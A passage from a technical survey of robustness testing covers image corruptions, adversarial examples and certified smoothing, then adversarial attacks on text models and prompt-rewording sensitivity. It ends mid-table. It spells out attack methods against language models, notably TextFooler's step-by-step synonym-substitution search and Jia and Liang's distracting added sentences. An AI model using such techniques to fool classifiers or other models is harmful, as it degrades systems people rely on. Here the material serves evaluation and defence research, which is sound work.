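In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more accurate on questions where none of the visual changes changed its answer. It answered 88% of these correctly, compared with 79% of all questions, which implies about 56% accuracy on questions where at least one visual change did. Accuracy was 91% on questions where its answer also stayed the same under rewording and translation, but these made up only 43% of the total.

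Stability in small models also helped predict whether a larger one was right. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier on which questions were stable for the open models, then used it to pick out questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash had probably answered correctly. With 92% of its picks right, the classifier found 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% at the same precision when using Gemini's own confidence. This suggests that some questions are hard for many models.

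Much of this may reflect the model's confidence, which correlated with visual stability (0.76). But Jung and colleagues found that a model's confidence on the original picture barely predicted whether its answer would change. One possible reason is that their models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and a model can be confident in its final answer even when an earlier choice between words was close. In one of their examples, Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text for two nearly identical pictures until it wrote "a" for one and "another" for the other, and it then reached different answers.

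Stability is therefore useful evidence that an answer is right, but 12% of the visually stable answers were still wrong.

### Corruptions that are already in the training data

Hendrycks and Dietterich told researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's images, and discouraged training on the same corruptions. These requests were easy to follow when networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but are much harder to follow when they train on billions of images from the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a very large collection of web images, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C.

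The LAION-C benchmark uses six distortions expected to be rare even on the web. One replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar color, and another redraws the image as bent vertical lines. Across nine models, scores on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on older benchmarks.

This doesn't prove that familiarity explains the high scores on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues tuned LAION-C's strongest corruption levels until either people or a standard model could only guess, so LAION-C would be hard even for a model that had seen such pictures. Training the same model with and without corrupted images would separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 participants, who looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds, and this result is more impressive because the test is so hard.

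If a model has learned from foggy photographs, its ImageNet-C score is still fair evidence that it can recognize things in fog. But the score is weak evidence that the model will cope with a kind of damage it has never seen.

### Natural images chosen because a model failed

Some test sets contain only unaltered photographs but are still selected using a model's errors. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 such photographs. Its creators downloaded many photographs for each class and removed each one if a ResNet-50 classified it correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), they also manually removed photographs that contained several objects.

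ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs selected because ResNet-50 misclassifies them. They are adversarial examples in the sense used here because they come from a search against a model, and accuracy on them can't show how often a classifier fails on ordinary photographs. If a network mislabels 5% of a million pictures and someone keeps only those 50,000, the network will score zero on the resulting set. Other networks also do badly on ImageNet-A, so the filter found pictures that are hard for more than one model. But ImageNet-A can't fairly compare ResNet-50 with other networks, because the filter removed pictures based only on ResNet-50's correct answers.

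Researchers can make the same kind of selection after a blind change. To test a method for undoing changed answers, Jung and colleagues collected altered pictures that had changed a particular model's answer. Their method restored the original answer for 44% to 67% of these, depending on the model and the type of change. Such a collection is useful for testing a repair, but measuring the share of pictures affected requires an unfiltered set, which they used for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

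## Do errors in random noise imply adversarial examples?

For a linear classifier, errors in random noise do imply adversarial examples, because the error rate in noise determines the distance from the original input to the nearest error. Deep networks roughly follow the same rule. Ford and colleagues therefore argued that adversarial examples should not surprise anyone who knows how often a network fails on noisy images.

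### From a noise error rate to a distance

Take an image that a linear classifier labels correctly, and let d be its Euclidean distance from the boundary, beyond which every answer is wrong. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, no matter how many pixels there are. The noisy image is an error when this number exceeds d, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. Solving for d gives

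d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, from the clean input. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A 1% error rate at distance 5.54 therefore implies an error about 24 times closer. With only three input values, the typical noise length would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. The ratio of noise length to error distance grows with √n for the same reason that an aligned change affects the output more than a random one in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model.

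The formula can also be used to calculate the error rate from the distance. If the nearest error is 0.5 away and σ is still 0.1, the noise has to push five standard deviations in one particular direction, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. Someone who tried ten thousand random noisy copies would have a 0.3% chance of seeing a mistake. But a change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by only 0.009. A model can therefore make no mistakes in random testing and still have an adversarial example that differs from the original image by too little for anyone to see.

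### How well real networks fit

The boundary of a deep network isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how much that affects the distance to the nearest error. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. If the boundary were flat, the distance would be 2.33 times the noise level. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the measured distance was close to that. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than its noise results predicted. The search can miss the nearest error, so all the measured distances are upper limits on the true ones.

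Individual images fit less neatly. These three are from the paper's two-dimensional slices through image space, with predictions computed from the formula:

| Image and wrong label | σ | Noisy copies misclassified | Predicted distance | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.115 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet panda, "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 0.189 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |

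(For the frog, the paper prints a prediction of 0.081. That would fit an error rate of 2.1%, so one of its two numbers is probably a misprint.)

The frog error was farther away than predicted, which could mean that the search missed a closer one. The poodle error was closer than predicted, which can't happen with a flat boundary, so the boundary must bend toward the panda. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an image labeled "indri" at a distance of only 0.024 from the same panda, so the error rate for one wrong label is a poor guide to how close the nearest error of any kind is.

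Ford and colleagues found better evidence by averaging many noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image, all of which the network had misclassified. Each copy was at a distance of about 2.8 from the original. Their average was 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it. Averaging had largely cancelled the random parts of the noise, leaving the direction that the errors shared.

### What holds for any classifier

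The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell proved in 1975, needs no assumption about the boundary. Let E be any error set, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of an image falls in it. If μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within

−σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. This is the same expression as before, and a flat boundary is the arrangement that keeps noisy copies as far from errors as possible. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images have an error within 0.23, whatever the classifier.

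The inequality guarantees nothing about the clean image. A classifier could be wrong on exactly those images more than 5.71 from a particular CIFAR-10 photograph. About 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 would be that far away, and most of the others would be just short of that distance, so they would have errors close by. But the photograph itself would have no error within 5.71. Conversely, a tiny region of errors right next to the photograph would almost never show up in noisy copies. The theorem therefore links noise errors only to adversarial changes of noisy images, and their link to ordinary adversarial examples is an empirical finding about real networks.

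Ford and colleagues found that five networks were already close to the limit the inequality sets. For these networks, the distance from noisy images to the nearest error can grow much larger only if the error rate in noise falls drastically. To keep typical noisy images a distance of at least 5 from any error at σ = 0.6, a network would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. In practice, Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.15, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

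Because of this connection, measuring accuracy in random noise is also a quick check on new defenses. Ford and colleagues tested several defenses that had only hidden the gradient, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and found that none improved accuracy in noise. But a defense that works can also fail this check. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network withstands small changes to each pixel, apparently by rounding pixels toward black or white, yet it scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, while an ordinary network scored 96.9%.

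### Turning noise errors into a guarantee

A different classifier can close the gap that the inequality leaves around the clean image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any network and build a "smoothed" classifier from it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change with a Euclidean length below

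R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. When all that anyone knows about p_B is that it is at most 1 − p_A, this becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and a top answer that wins 99% of the time, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If it wins only 60% of the time, R is 0.13.

The proof bounds the worst case. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all networks that give the top answer on a share p_A of the original cloud, the one whose share falls most after the move has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its share on the moved cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Every other such network keeps at least that share. A pocket of errors beside the photograph no longer changes the top answer, because it contains hardly any of the noisy copies.

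Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This left at most a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for all 50,000 validation images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius can be at most about 3.8σ. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, and accuracy on unchanged ImageNet images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

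Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that a classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius at least that large. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised it considerably by putting a diffusion model trained to remove noise from images in front of an ordinary classifier, without retraining either. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists this method's results at larger radii, along with those of DensePure, which removes the noise in several steps and takes a vote. The last row of the table is LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a network designed to give guarantees without noise.

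| Method | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 | 71% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| DensePure, 2022 | – | 67.0% | 42.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | – | 22.4% | – |

The DensePure figures may be too high. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reran the method and classified between 45.2% and 68.4% of unchanged images correctly, depending on the setting. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unchanged images. Two other papers report better results than the 2022 diffusion method. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to handle the denoiser's mistakes. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) improved results mainly at the larger radii, with about as much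 computation as ordinary smoothing.

LipNeXt's scores can't change by more than the input does, so its prediction is guaranteed to stay the same within a radius equal to the top class's lead over the next one, divided by √2. Computing this radius takes one run of the network, and the guarantee is certain rather than very probable. Certified accuracy is 41.2% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14).

These radii are small for photographs. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly moves each value by about two-thirds of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. The usual ImageNet attack budget of 4/255 per value allows a length of about 6.1, larger than every radius in the table. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable. A network that is confidently wrong about an image can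 get a large radius for its wrong answer.

The guarantee covers only the kind of change that the radius measures. Shifting an image by one pixel usually changes it by far more than the radius. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) extends smoothing to changes in the content of images such as faces, but its radii measure distance in a different geometry, so they can't be compared with pixel radii.

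### Fog, contrast and new photographs

Ford and colleagues tested whether robustness to noise and attacks carries over to other corruptions, using the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The figures are accuracy averaged over five severities:

| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
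| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Both kinds of training raised average accuracy but greatly lowered accuracy on images with fog or contrast changes. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% with adversarial training and to 19.4% with noise training. This may be because both methods train a network to ignore faint patterns, and lowering the contrast makes every pattern faint.

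Robustness to noise can also be narrow. When Ford and colleagues added the heaviest Gaussian noise directly to images, an ImageNet network trained on noisy images scored 57%. The published ImageNet-C files contain the same kind of noise and look almost identical to people, but they are saved as JPEGs, and the network scored only 10% on them.

Real photographs differ from a test set in ways no one has programmed. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including several sets of unmodified photographs. More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so the team fitted a trend to ordinary models and measured how far each model was above it, which they called effective robustness.

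Effective robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most, but not reliably. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, but another model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data showed no benefit.

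Adversarial training did carry over to video. Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame among about 20 neighboring frames that people can barely tell apart. On one of the two video sets, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the trend. But the training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions still scored 8.5 points lower on those worst frames than the same network without the defense. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for models trained on billions of web images.

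### Why text has no such formula

The formula applies only when any change can be made smaller. Images allow this, and averaging many noise errors produced an error much closer to the original image because the random parts cancel. Text doesn't, since there is no way to average two misspelled questions or halve a typo. If a language model fails on 1% of randomly misspelled prompts, those are real failures, but the rate doesn't determine how few edits a search would need to make the model fail.

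The mathematics applies again when we add Gaussian noise to a model's embeddings, but a noisy embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. A radius in embedding space also doesn't show which rewordings are inside it.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) presents a general version of smoothing that can work without Gaussian noise or continuous inputs. For example, a tester could show a model 5 randomly chosen words of a 20-word review, hide the rest, and take a vote over many draws. Replacing one word affects only the 25% of draws that include it. If the right answer had 80% of the vote, it keeps at least 55%, so no single replacement can change the result. Two replacements affect up to 45% of draws, which could reduce the right answer's share to 35%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

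This kind of guarantee is based on the number of changed words, so it would cover swapping "good" for "bad", where the answer ought to change, but not a harmless paraphrase that replaces most of the sentence. LipNeXt's approach is also hard to apply to language models because they rely on attention, which multiplies parts of the input together. As a result, there is no fixed limit on how much a small change to the embeddings can alter attention's output. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

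## When does a changed text keep its meaning?

An image changed within a small pixel budget usually keeps its correct label, but limiting the number of changed words gives no such assurance for text. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, point out that if an attack only has to keep most of the words, "he's very friendly" counts as a valid change to "he's very adversarial". A complete rewrite, on the other hand, may say the same thing as the original. Testers therefore have to check whether each kind of edit could change the correct answer:

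| Change | Example | When the correct answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "thanks" becomes "thakns" | The typo makes another word ("from" becomes "form") or alters a number |
| Synonym | "kid" becomes "girl" | The new word is narrower or fits a different sense |
| Paraphrase | A question in new words | The rewrite drops a qualifier such as "only" or "at least" |
| Layout | New line breaks or capitals | The text is computer code, or "US" becomes "us" |
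| Option order | Answers A and C trade places | One option is "both A and B" |
| Irrelevant addition | A web link after a tweet | The added text bears on the question after all |
| Register | "why" becomes "wherefore" | The task is to judge the style, the period or the writer |

An edit can be harmless in one task but change the correct answer in another. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give the example of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" doesn't. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review would rarely matter. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of "wherefore" and "why". The two words mean the same thing, but swapping them changes the correct label if the task is to tell Modern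 English from Early Modern English.

### Adding a sentence instead of rewriting one

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) avoids paraphrase because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Instead, it adds a distracting sentence to the end of a Wikipedia paragraph and asks the original question about the paragraph.

For example, one attack started from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", then combined the altered question with a fake answer to make the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the right answer. Up to five versions remained per question, and the attack used whichever one led the model to its worst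 answer.

Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The average F1 of sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When they picked one approved sentence at random, without consulting the model, the average fell to 46.6, so about three-quarters of the drop occurred without any search.

These reading systems ignored differences that matter, such as the one between NBC and ABC, whereas a fooled image classifier reacts to a difference that doesn't. Jia and Liang called such systems overly stable. A model can therefore do very well on consistency tests and still miss changes in meaning.

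People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. But the lower score uses the worst result from up to five versions of each question, so it includes many ordinary mistakes. With one randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had fooled one system and found only one that contradicted the right answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

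### Replacing words with synonyms

In 2018, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin tried to preserve meaning by translating sentences into another language and back to generate paraphrases. They looked for paraphrases that changed a model's answer and turned them into general rules, such as replacing "What is" with "What's". A person can check a rule like this once instead of checking every altered sentence. Once a rule is found, anyone can apply it to new questions without querying the model.

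TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, runs a new search for each text. It sees only the model's answers and confidence scores, and works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the model's confidence in the right answer falls. Rank the words by this effect, leaving out common ones such as "the".
2. Take the highest-ranked word and look up as many as 50 near-synonyms, using embeddings designed to place synonyms close together.
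3. Keep only candidates with the same part of speech.
4. Put each candidate into the sentence, and discard it if a separate program for comparing sentences scores the new version as too different.
5. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers confidence most and move on to the next word.

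TextFooler changed a classifier's answer on one negative film review by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". On short film reviews, the attack replaced about one word in six and lowered the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model at the time, from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words, chosen at random, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3%.

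They also had people label the original and altered texts. The labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs, which seemed to show that the attack usually left the correct label unchanged.

### Did the successful attacks keep the meaning?

Michel and colleagues proposed that a valid attack on a translation system should preserve meaning in the source text and destroy it in the translation. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered source, from 0 to 1. Let q and q′ be the similarity between the system's translation and a correct one, before and after the attack. The attack succeeds if

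s + (q − q′)/q > 1

where the second term counts as zero if the translation didn't get worse. For example, if s is 0.85 and the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.42, the sum is 0.85 + 0.30 = 1.15. The translation has lost 30% of its score, while the source has lost only 15% of its similarity.

In one French-to-English test, an attack that could substitute any word averaged 0.98, so it damaged the source slightly more than the translation. An attack that only swapped letters averaged 1.09. These scores use an automatic measure based on shared runs of characters, which scores a misspelled word higher than a true synonym. Of the three automatic measures Michel and colleagues compared, it still agreed best with people's judgments.

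Morris and colleagues asked readers to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that synonym attacks preserved a text's meaning, and set 4 ("agree") as the passing score. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In one example, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", so a classifier that calls the altered review negative is arguably right.

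These ratings are much worse than those Jin and colleagues collected, partly because the questions were different. Jin and colleagues asked whether two sentences were similar, and Morris and colleagues argue that people may say yes just because few words differ. People can also give two sentences the same label without thinking they mean the same thing.

Morris and colleagues then added a grammar check to TextFooler and required much closer synonyms. Readers rated meaning preservation at about 4, but the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. Some of the remaining successful changes clearly kept the meaning. For example, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but its prediction changed when "film" became "films".

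*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) estimated from people's judgments of individual word swaps that 96% to 99% of the attacks it studied changed the meaning of the text. The chance of keeping the meaning falls quickly as an attack replaces more words. If each swap has an independent 50% chance of preserving the meaning, all three swaps in a text will preserve it only 12.5% of the time.

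This evidence strongly suggests that the early success rates greatly exaggerated BERT's sensitivity to synonyms, but it doesn't show that BERT was robust to rewording in general. Strict filters also reject some rewrites that keep the meaning, and these attacks replaced only individual words, so they couldn't find paraphrases of whole sentences that would fool the model.

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, searched for pairs of sentences that two models ranked in opposite order of likelihood, then asked people which sentence in each pair was more likely to occur. They therefore didn't have to decide whether an edit preserves meaning. BERT rated "This is the week you have been dying" as more likely than "That is the narrative we have been sold", but all ten people who saw this pair chose the second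 sentence. The method reveals clear mistakes, but it tests how well a model predicts which sentences sound natural, not whether rewording a question changes the model's answer.

### Changes chosen without consulting the model

A blind rule doesn't choose edits for the harm they do, but it can still change the text's meaning. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared artificial typos with real mistakes from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' essays. They scored translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation. One French-to-English system scored 42.5 on clean text, 10.5 with two letters swapped in every word of four or more letters, and 17.4 with natural mistakes.

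Natural mistakes did less damage, but they affected only about 41% of the words. Both tests used far more errors than most writing contains. The natural mistakes are more realistic, but many of the French ones were wrong verb forms or words that sound alike, which can change the meaning more than a swapped letter does. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) describes a reasonable compromise of training on artificial errors and testing on natural ones.

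*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made blind testing more systematic with CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. CheckList's invariance tests check whether a model's answer stays the same after changes that shouldn't affect it, so testers don't need to know the correct answer. The paper tested five systems that label text as positive, negative or neutral on tweets to airlines. Swapping two neighboring letters caused failures in 3.8% to 10.4% of cases, and changing place names caused failures in 6.4% to 20.8%.

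The changes in an invariance test don't always preserve meaning. If a customer's request for an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba is changed to name Canada, the request is different but the tone is the same. If the task were to find the destination, the answer should change. CheckList also has directional tests, for changes that should affect the answer in a known way. For example, a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates should keep its answer when a name is changed in both, but should classify them as different when the name is changed in only one. Directional tests catch models that are overly stable, like those Jia and Liang tested.

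In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) asked 20 people to compare altered texts with the originals. One set contained typos, changed capitals, repeated words, verbs that didn't agree with their subjects, and changed tenses. On average, participants judged 94% of these texts understandable and unchanged in meaning.

The texts in the other set had words deleted, shuffled or replaced with synonyms, or had negations added or removed. Of these texts, 39% still made sense and fitted the original label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. Moradi and Samwald filtered the deletions, synonyms and negations by hand before testing models on them, which took about a minute per text. They didn't filter the texts with shuffled words, so scores on those reflect both model errors and garbled questions like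 "What is the common most color eye?"

Even a 94% validity rate can be too low. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 texts and 60 of them change meaning. A good model changes its answer on all 60, and also on 2% of the other 940, or about 19. About 76% of its changed answers are therefore correct responses to a new meaning. The problem is worse when the tester searches for alterations that change the model's answer, because changing the meaning is an easy way to do that. Testers therefore need to check the apparent failures as well as a random sample of all the altered texts.

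Some of the drops in accuracy that Moradi and Samwald report are too large for invalid changes alone to explain. Adding one letter to each question lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, from 93.1% to 79.2% when it sorted questions by type. If about 6% of the altered questions were invalid, they would account for less than half of that drop.

### Using models to check paraphrases

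Language models now paraphrase well enough for testers to use them to reword whole prompts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) shows one careful way to do this. Its 285 prompts describe situations such as a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolor both getting wet in the rain, and ask which to deal with first. The researchers measured how often models chose the person or animal, despite the low risk to it, over a more vulnerable object.

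To check whether the wording mattered, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each prompt once. Its instructions were to keep every fact and number, keep the two options in order, and add no new dangers or moral rules. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash then judged each rewrite separately on four points:

- whether it had the same meaning
- whether it kept the task's constraints
- whether it was natural English
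- whether the wording had really changed

The last requirement stops near-copies from making models look stable. If either judge objected on any point, the researchers dropped the rewrite. They kept 262 rewrites, read 50 of them, and found none that changed the meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, the share of the 262 that changed the meaning could still be as high as about 6%.

Four models then answered each accepted rewrite four times. Their rates of choosing the person or animal changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate, for instance, fell from 14.7% to 11.7%. For a model called Jev, the interval ran from about −22 to +10 points, so the test could easily have missed a large shift. The comparison also covers only overall rates, which can stay the same even when answers to individual prompts change.

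GLM 5.3 Flash was both a judge and one of the four models tested. If the model misread a rewrite, it might have rejected it as a change in meaning, removing a case where its answer was likely to change. Using judges that were not being tested would avoid this. Li and colleagues conclude only that the results were robust to these rewrites, not to rewording in general.

### When hesitation is evidence

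Both judges might approve a rewrite that keeps every stated fact but changes how sure the writer sounds. Suppose a patient writes to a medical chatbot, "My right arm went numb at eight this morning." A tester changes this to "I think my right arm went numb around, um, eight this morning? I'm not sure."

If the question is which arm went numb, the correct answer is the same. But sudden numbness can be a sign of a stroke, and doctors need to know when it started because clot-dissolving drugs are suitable only in the first few hours. "I'm not sure" makes the stated time less reliable, so it changes information relevant to treatment. The "um" is harder to classify because it adds no claim, but trouble finding words can itself be a symptom of a stroke. A chatbot that responds more urgently to the hesitant message may be right, even though it would fail a consistency test.

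The tester could split the rewrite into two edits, one that adds doubt about the time and one that adds only "um". Clinicians who haven't seen the chatbot's answers could then judge each version. Each clinician should read only one version, because seeing the original alongside the rewrite makes it easier to dismiss the hesitation as noise. If the clinicians give the same advice for the original and the edited version, the edit suits an invariance test. If they treat the hesitant version as more urgent, a directional test is better, and the chatbot fails if its advice becomes less urgent. If clinicians reading the same version disagree, the tester should leave that case out of the score because there is no agreed answer to test against.

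## How much do language models' answers change when a prompt is reworded?

Rewording a prompt usually changes a recent language model's overall score only a little, but it can change whether many individual answers are right. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, the same science questions with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point across the 12 wordings. But people checked its answers to 50 of the questions and found that it got 7 right with some wordings and wrong with others.

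Earlier studies reported differences of tens of points in overall accuracy. Researchers still disagree about how much of that came from the models and how much from the scoring.

### Four measures

Suppose a model answers four yes-or-no questions, each in four wordings, and the right answer is always yes:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
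| Wording A | yes | yes | no | yes | 75% right |
| Wording B | yes | no | yes | yes | 75% right |
| Wording C | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% right |
| Wording D | yes | yes | no | yes | 75% right |
| Consistency (pairs of answers that agree) | 100% | 50% | 33% | 50% | 58% |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Worst-prompt score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The spread is the gap between the scores of the best and worst wordings. In this example, every wording scores 75% on the whole test, so the spread is zero if we use the same wording for every question. If we pick the best and worst wording separately for each question, the scores are 100% and 25%, so the spread is 75 points. Papers use both versions, and they can give very different results for the same answers.

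The sensitivity measure comes from Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*. They work out how often the model gives each possible answer across all the rewordings, then compute the normalized entropy

S = −Σ p(c)·ln p(c) / ln C

where p(c) is the share of answer c and C is the number of possible answers. Sensitivity is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if the model gives every answer equally often. Like consistency, it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. (Errica and colleagues also define a "consistency", but theirs compares the model's answers to different items of the same class.)

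High sensitivity sometimes reveals a problem with the prompt. Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 70B sort questions into classes such as "Number" and "Entity", using 30 rewordings of the instructions. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, such as when the telephone was invented, and the instructions didn't specify which class dates belonged to. After the researchers added a sentence saying that dates count as numbers, the model's correct answers to these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300.

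### Asking the same prompt again

A language model normally picks each token at random, using the probabilities it has computed, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, however anyone words it. If we try eleven wordings, its expected worst-prompt score is only 31%, the chance of getting all eleven right, even though the wording makes no difference. The baseline for comparison should therefore be one prompt run eleven times, which would give the same expected score.

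Sensitivity also needs a baseline. A model that is equally likely to say yes or no whatever the wording has a sensitivity of 1, the maximum, even though the wording has no effect on its answers. Subtracting the average entropy of its answers to each individual prompt would leave only the part due to wording.

Errica and colleagues avoided most of this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable token. But this can make a tiny shift in probability look like a complete reversal. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% with one wording and 49% with another, it will always answer yes to the first and no to the second.

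In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four open models how much they agreed with up to 239 policy statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. They sampled 30 answers to every prompt, which gave a baseline for how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. They also reworded the statements in four ways meant to keep the meaning. For example, "organizers should be able to request a certificate" might become "it is the certificate that organizers should be able to request".

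They then split the variance of the answers into the parts due to repeated sampling, rewording and the choice of policy. The table shows each part as a typical difference between two answers, in points on the scale. The ranges cover the four kinds of rewording.

| Model | Same prompt again | Reworded statement | Different policy |
|---|---|---|---|
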